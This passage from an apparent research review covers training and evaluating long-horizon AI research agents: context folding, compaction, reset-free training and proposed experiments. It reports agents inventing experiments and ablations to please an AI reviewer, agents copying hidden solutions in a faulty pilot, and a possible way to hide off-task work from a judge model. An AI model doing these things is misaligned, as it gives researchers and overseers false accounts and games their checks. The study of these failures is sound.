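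*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) comes closest to testing what happens when the writing agent has better information. The system, Jr. AI Scientist, starts from a published paper and tries to improve that paper's method. The papers it wrote described additional experiments that had never taken place, usually in the analysis sections, where readers are less likely to notice. Telling the writing agent not to invent results did not stop this. Giving it clear summaries of every experiment and its results helped more, which suggests that missing information was part of the problem, but some invented experiments remained.

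The same project also shows how an incentive can produce false reports. When an AI reviewer complained that a draft had too few ablation studies, which remove parts of a method to see how much each contributes, the writing agent often invented some, and the review score went up. On one topic, the highest-scoring papers contained more false numbers and claims than the paper the researchers selected. An agent can do this without planning to deceive, just by revising until the reviewer is satisfied.

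The harness can also bias a report toward flattering results without the model's involvement. In both systems that Luo and colleagues tested, the mechanism that selected experiments for the report had access to their test scores and tended to select those with high scores. A missing negative result may therefore reflect how the developers designed that mechanism rather than the model's memory or goals.

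An evaluator could rule out forgetting in some cases by asking the agent directly about its plan. The evaluator would have to ask before the agent could reopen its files, since otherwise the agent might answer correctly by rereading the plan. Better memory alone would not have fixed most of the reports in Fei and colleagues' collection, because the agents had already named the serious flaws themselves.

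Agents can produce weak research without misreporting their experiments. When Kirgis and colleagues reviewed the logs behind their two rejected papers, they found no misrepresentation of experiments, perhaps partly because the lead agents double-checked their subagents' work.

The filter project could provide a more decisive test. An evaluator could cut the computing budget halfway through, so that the agent has to drop two of its six runs, and then compare four versions of the writing stage that vary whether the agent is shown the plan again and whether it is promised full credit for disclosing every change. If seeing the plan was enough to make the agent disclose the missing runs, it had probably forgotten them. If only the promise made a difference, the agent had either dismissed the change as unimportant or concealed it, and its reasoning logs might show which. The evaluator would also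 have to record whether the agent reopened the plan file on its own, because the promise could prompt it to check what it had forgotten.

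## Does training on whole tasks teach coherence?

Notes, reminders and better handoffs change what an agent sees during a run. Developers can also change the model itself by training it on whole tasks. If integration can be trained separately, this training should raise success on whole tasks by more than would be expected from the model's improvement on single stages.

### One reward for hundreds of actions

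In end-to-end reinforcement learning, a model attempts whole tasks and receives a reward for the final outcome. With GRPO, a common method, the model attempts the same task several times, and software or a judge scores each attempt, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training algorithm then calculates each attempt's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

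Suppose a model attempts the filter project eight times and succeeds twice. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. The algorithm makes everything the model wrote in the successful attempts more likely and everything it wrote in the failed ones less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

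*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin et al., 2026) points out that every action in an attempt gets the same advantage, however much it contributed. This makes a planning mistake hard to learn from. In one attempt, the agent might plan to use the same learning rate for both datasets, then write sound code, discover the leaked test questions and correctly repeat the runs. The attempt fails because the comparison is unfair, so training discourages the careful repeats as much as the bad plan. In another attempt, the agent might plan to tune the learning rate separately for each dataset but build its table from the invalid results. This also fails, so training discourages the good plan.

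These errors average out over many attempts, but slowly. Suppose the good plan succeeds 20% of the time and the bad plan 10%, and four of the eight attempts use each plan. The good plan will have more successes only 44% of the time, the plans will tie 40% of the time, and the bad plan will have more successes 16% of the time. Chen and colleagues describe in their survey how a single final reward becomes sparser and noisier per step as tasks get longer.

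Intermediate rewards give feedback sooner. A developer could reward the agent as soon as its plan includes separate tuning, but someone would first have to know that separate tuning matters and write a test for it. Paying people to judge every step is expensive. According to Chen and colleagues, the standard study of step-by-step rewards for mathematics problems needed 800,000 human labels.

Branching runs can show how good a plan is without such labels. A developer could save the project after the planning stage and have the model finish it several times from each plan. If runs from one plan succeed more often, the difference can be attributed to the plan. *ReSum* (2026) reports that branching at the points where a reasoning model summarises its work raised accuracy by 4% and shortened attempts by 18.6%. In a research project, though, every branch would have to repeat all the later experiments.

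Yin and colleagues avoid the extra runs by comparing attempts they already have. Whenever the model compacts its context, it writes a summary that cites the earlier actions that mattered. Cited actions get extra credit if they recur only in successful attempts and extra blame if they recur only in failed ones. On BrowseComp-Plus, which asks hard questions about a fixed collection of documents, Qwen3-32B scored 47.0% with this method and 36.9% with a similar method that also used summaries but gave every action equal credit. The test had only 83 questions.

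The method also assumes that each action contributes to the outcome independently of the others. This assumption is least accurate for the decisions that integration depends on. For example, a plan to tune separately helps only if the agent later follows it.

### Training a model to manage its own memory

The final reward can also train what a model writes for its own later use. If a summary leaves out "separately on each dataset" and the project fails, training makes similar summaries less likely. *SUMONE* (2026) describes an alternative that does not use task success. This method hides parts of the old history and rewards summaries that allow another model to reconstruct them, which encourages the summariser to preserve information whether or not the agent later needs it.

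Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, trained agents to clear finished work from their context. The agent opens a branch for a subtask, works there, and returns a short message about the outcome. The harness then removes the branch's steps from the context and keeps only the message. In the filter project, the agent could tune the baseline's learning rate in a branch and return the best value with a note explaining the choice.

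When Sun and colleagues rewarded only the final outcome, agents left long tool outputs in the main context and often kept working in a branch after finishing its subtask. On software repair, the share of runs they finished within the context limit fell from 78% to 61%. When Sun and colleagues added penalties for overfilling the main context, straying from a branch's subtask and making failed tool calls, the share rose to 96%.

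They also trained agents that handled their history in other ways, using the same 36-billion-parameter model and data. The table gives accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus.

| How the agent handled its history | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept everything, 32,000-token window | 28.6% | 44.6% | 16.0 |
| Kept everything, 327,000-token window | 47.8% | 54.0% | 6.2 |
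| Summarised whenever a 32,000-token window was full | 38.6% | 52.7% | 14.1 |
| Folded finished work, final reward only | 42.0% | 56.7% | 14.7 |
| Folded finished work, with penalties | 42.0% | 62.0% | 20.0 |

Folding with penalties worked best. But the agent with a small window and no way to manage its memory gained 16 points, more than the agents that learned to summarise or fold from the final reward alone, so much of the improvement probably came from better searching. The evidence for folding is stronger on software repair, where it gained 8.8 points with the penalties and 7.2 without them, compared with 4.4 for the small-window agent.

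*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) separated learning to write summaries from learning to use them. The researchers used a second model, called a critic, to predict the final reward at each point in a run. An action gets credit if the predicted reward rises after it. Compaction splits a run into segments, so an early summary could look as if it came just before the final outcome. To correct for this, they multiplied each segment's credit by (γλ)ᴺ, where N is the number of tokens the model wrote in later segments and γλ is slightly below 1. Without this correction, the larger of their two models scored 63.0% instead of 66.4% on software repair.

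The table compares four versions of each model, all tested with compaction on. The first figure is for software repair (SWE-bench Verified) and the second is for command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.0).

| Training | GLM-4.7-Flash | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 50.5%, 13.5% | 59.8%, 21.3% |
| Without compaction | 48.2%, 12.4% | 62.5%, 23.6% |
| With compaction, but no training on writing summaries | 54.5%, 12.4% | 64.5%, 21.7% |
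| With compaction and training on writing summaries | 56.0%, 20.2% | 66.4%, 26.2% |

Training GLM-4.7-Flash without compaction raised its software repair score from 47.3% to 52.5% when it was also tested without compaction. With compaction, the trained model did slightly worse than the untrained one. The model got better at working within one context window but not at continuing from a summary, as the separate-ability view would predict. For the larger GLM-4.5-Air, however, the gains carried over to working with compaction.

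Training the models to write summaries raised their scores by 1.5 to 7.8 points, and the larger model's summaries became longer and more detailed. In another test, Li and colleagues changed only the model that wrote the working agent's summaries. The agent's score on software repair ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%, so the quality of the summaries matters.

This kind of training can be unstable because, as Shao, Miao and colleagues (2025) explain, a model that changes how it summarises also changes what it will see later in the run. Their paper, *FoldAct*, calculates the training signals for summaries and for other actions separately. Developers already use such methods. Li and colleagues report that theirs was used in training GLM-5.2, an open model, and Yin and colleagues cite Cursor's Composer 2 as another model that learned compaction through reinforcement learning.

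### Skills that fail outside clean starting states

Training on separate stages may leave a model unprepared for the states that its own earlier work produces. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (Rui, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens with a simulated household robot that had learned skills such as moving to an object, picking it up and opening a door from human demonstrations. The skills succeeded in 90 of 104 attempts when tested from clean starting states.

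In 30 runs of whole tasks, such as making popcorn, the robot completed an average of 19.5% of the planned steps and almost never finished the task. One skill could succeed but make the next one harder. For example, the robot might move to a place where it could see a can but not reach it, or open a door in a way that moved the next object out of view.

Small errors alone probably don't explain such a large effect. If every step had succeeded at the overall rate of 87% and each run had ended at its first failure, the robot would have completed about 45% of the steps on average. This comparison is rough because Rui and colleagues scored the separate skills and the whole tasks differently, and some skills had only six or seven tests.

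A stricter check that objects were within reach fixed one task, but in most failures the robot could not act well enough from the state it was in. Rui and colleagues therefore propose training on the states that earlier skills leave behind, though they did not test this. A research agent might need similar practice, because working in a tidy folder does not prepare it for one with two sets of results.

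### Working through tasks without a reset

In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of training on software agents. First, they measured how existing models performed in single sessions of up to 20 assistant tasks on a simulated smartphone, or up to 40 software issues from one project. The conversation and the agent's own files carried over from task to task. The tasks and grading were the same as when agents did each task in a fresh session.

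Average scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but fell by 5.9 points for DeepSeek v4 Pro. Reliability fell more widely, with the share of tasks that a model solved in every attempt dropping in eight of nine comparisons. On the software issues, this share fell from 44.5% to 36.9% for GPT-5.4, although its average score fell by only 0.2 points.

Agents reused earlier work to save effort and repeated its mistakes. One agent wrote a script that stopped after reading 130 contacts, then reused it in later tasks without checking whether there were more. All three models did worse on the software issues with a context window of one million tokens, which kept more of the history, than with one of 200,000.

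Froger and colleagues then trained Muse Glimmer-30B, a smaller model, on assistant tasks. In the sequential version, each attempt started with a saved history of about 100,000 tokens from earlier tasks, only about a quarter of which had succeeded. The model then did six more tasks without a reset. The reward for each task was 85% its own score and 15% the average score on the tasks after it. This gave the model an incentive to leave its files and context in a usable state.

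The table shows success on the software issues, which were not part of this training.

| Training on assistant tasks | Each issue in a fresh session | Issues in one long session | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 25.6% | −20.2 |
| Single tasks | 46.3% | 24.4% | −21.9 |
| Single tasks after a long history | 47.6% | 41.3% | −6.3 |
| Six-task sequences without a long history | 47.6% | 36.9% | −10.7 |
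| Six-task sequences after a long history | 48.0% | 42.0% | −6.0 |

Sequential training after a long history raised success by 16.4 points in long sessions but by only 2.2 points in fresh ones. If the two had risen in proportion, success in long sessions would have risen by about 1.2 points. This is strong evidence that developers can train a model to handle long sessions largely separately from its skill at single tasks. The benefit also carried over to a new field and a different harness.

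But training on single tasks after a long history worked almost as well as training on whole sequences, so the model mainly needed experience of long, messy histories. Adding sequences cut output tokens by 21% to 41% across the three sets of test tasks. The reward for later tasks may have helped slightly, since success in long sessions was lower without it (39.1%), but the difference could be due to chance.

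The software issues also did not depend on one another, and each began from the right version of the code. The model had to avoid being misled by its history, but it did not have to stay consistent with its earlier decisions as it would in a research project. Some of the improvement came from the model doing more work on each issue. Before training, it wrote 3,800 tokens per issue in long sessions, compared with 19,600 in fresh sessions. After sequential training, it wrote 8,700 per issue in long sessions and did more than twice as much testing.

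The best evidence on dependent work comes from MemoryArena, a benchmark in which later sessions build on earlier ones. Sequential training raised success on its physics problems from 35% to 55%, while training on single tasks lowered it to 25%. Froger and colleagues did not report MemoryArena results for single tasks after a long history, so the gain may again have come mostly from experience with long histories.

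### Other explanations for the gains

Better performance on individual steps could explain many of the improvements in these experiments. In their main comparisons, Yin, Sun, Li and their colleagues report success on whole tasks, but not on isolated subtasks before and after training. Froger and colleagues report both kinds of score, but their components are complete, unrelated tasks rather than stages of one project. Their sequential training also used about 25,000 GPU-hours, compared with 15,000 for single-task training, although single-task training had produced so little improvement that more of it might not have helped.

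In weak models, skill at individual steps may also be hard to separate from skill at integration. According to *ACM* (2026), the benefits of managing context become measurable only once a model is good enough to sustain a long run. A model might therefore have to improve at individual steps before training on integration makes a visible difference.

Training can also reward work that only looks finished. Chen and colleagues warn that poorly grounded step rewards tend to favour plausible steps over correct ones. During training, Sun and colleagues used a small model to judge whether a branch had stayed within its subtask, based on the branch's instructions and final message. An agent could in principle avoid the penalty for straying by leaving the unrelated work out of that message.

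In a pilot test by Froger and colleagues, agents quickly exploited a faulty setup. They found the correct solutions in the project's hidden history, remembered where to look, and solved every issue from the third onwards. Froger and colleagues excluded these results, but training in such an environment would have rewarded the agents for copying.

This problem could be worse in research, where no automatic test can recognise a good paper. If the reward came from an AI reviewer, training could strengthen Jr. AI Scientist's habit of inventing experiments to satisfy its reviewer.

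### A training experiment on research projects

Researchers could test whether training on whole projects improves integration by training three copies of one model on the same research projects, with the same harness and amount of compute.

| Copy | Training | What it could learn |
|---|---|---|
| A | Single stages with clean inputs | Better steps |
| B | Single stages within a project, after the history and files of earlier attempts | Better steps and how to work from messy states |
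| C | Whole projects, with a reward at the end | The same, plus how to make early decisions that help later stages |

The researchers would test every copy on new projects from another field, stage by stage and as a whole, before and after training. Suppose copy C's stage scores multiply to 0.50 before training and 0.55 after it, while its success on whole projects rises from 0.25 to 0.40. Better performance on the stages alone would raise that success only to 0.275, so most of the gain would come from a smaller integration residual. Practice with messy states would be enough to explain the gain if copy B also reached 0.40. If only copy C did, training on whole projects would have taught the model something beyond what that practice teaches.

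The final checks would have to differ from those used as rewards, so that a model could not pass just by learning to satisfy the grader. In the filter project, the checks could test whether the agent tuned separately on each dataset, used only valid runs, answered the original question and disclosed every change of plan. The researchers would score these separately from the quality of the research. They should also give every copy the same limit on tokens and experiments during testing, because a copy that used more of either could look more coherent for that reason alone. They would need to repeat the training several times, since a single run could produce an unusually good or bad copy by chance.
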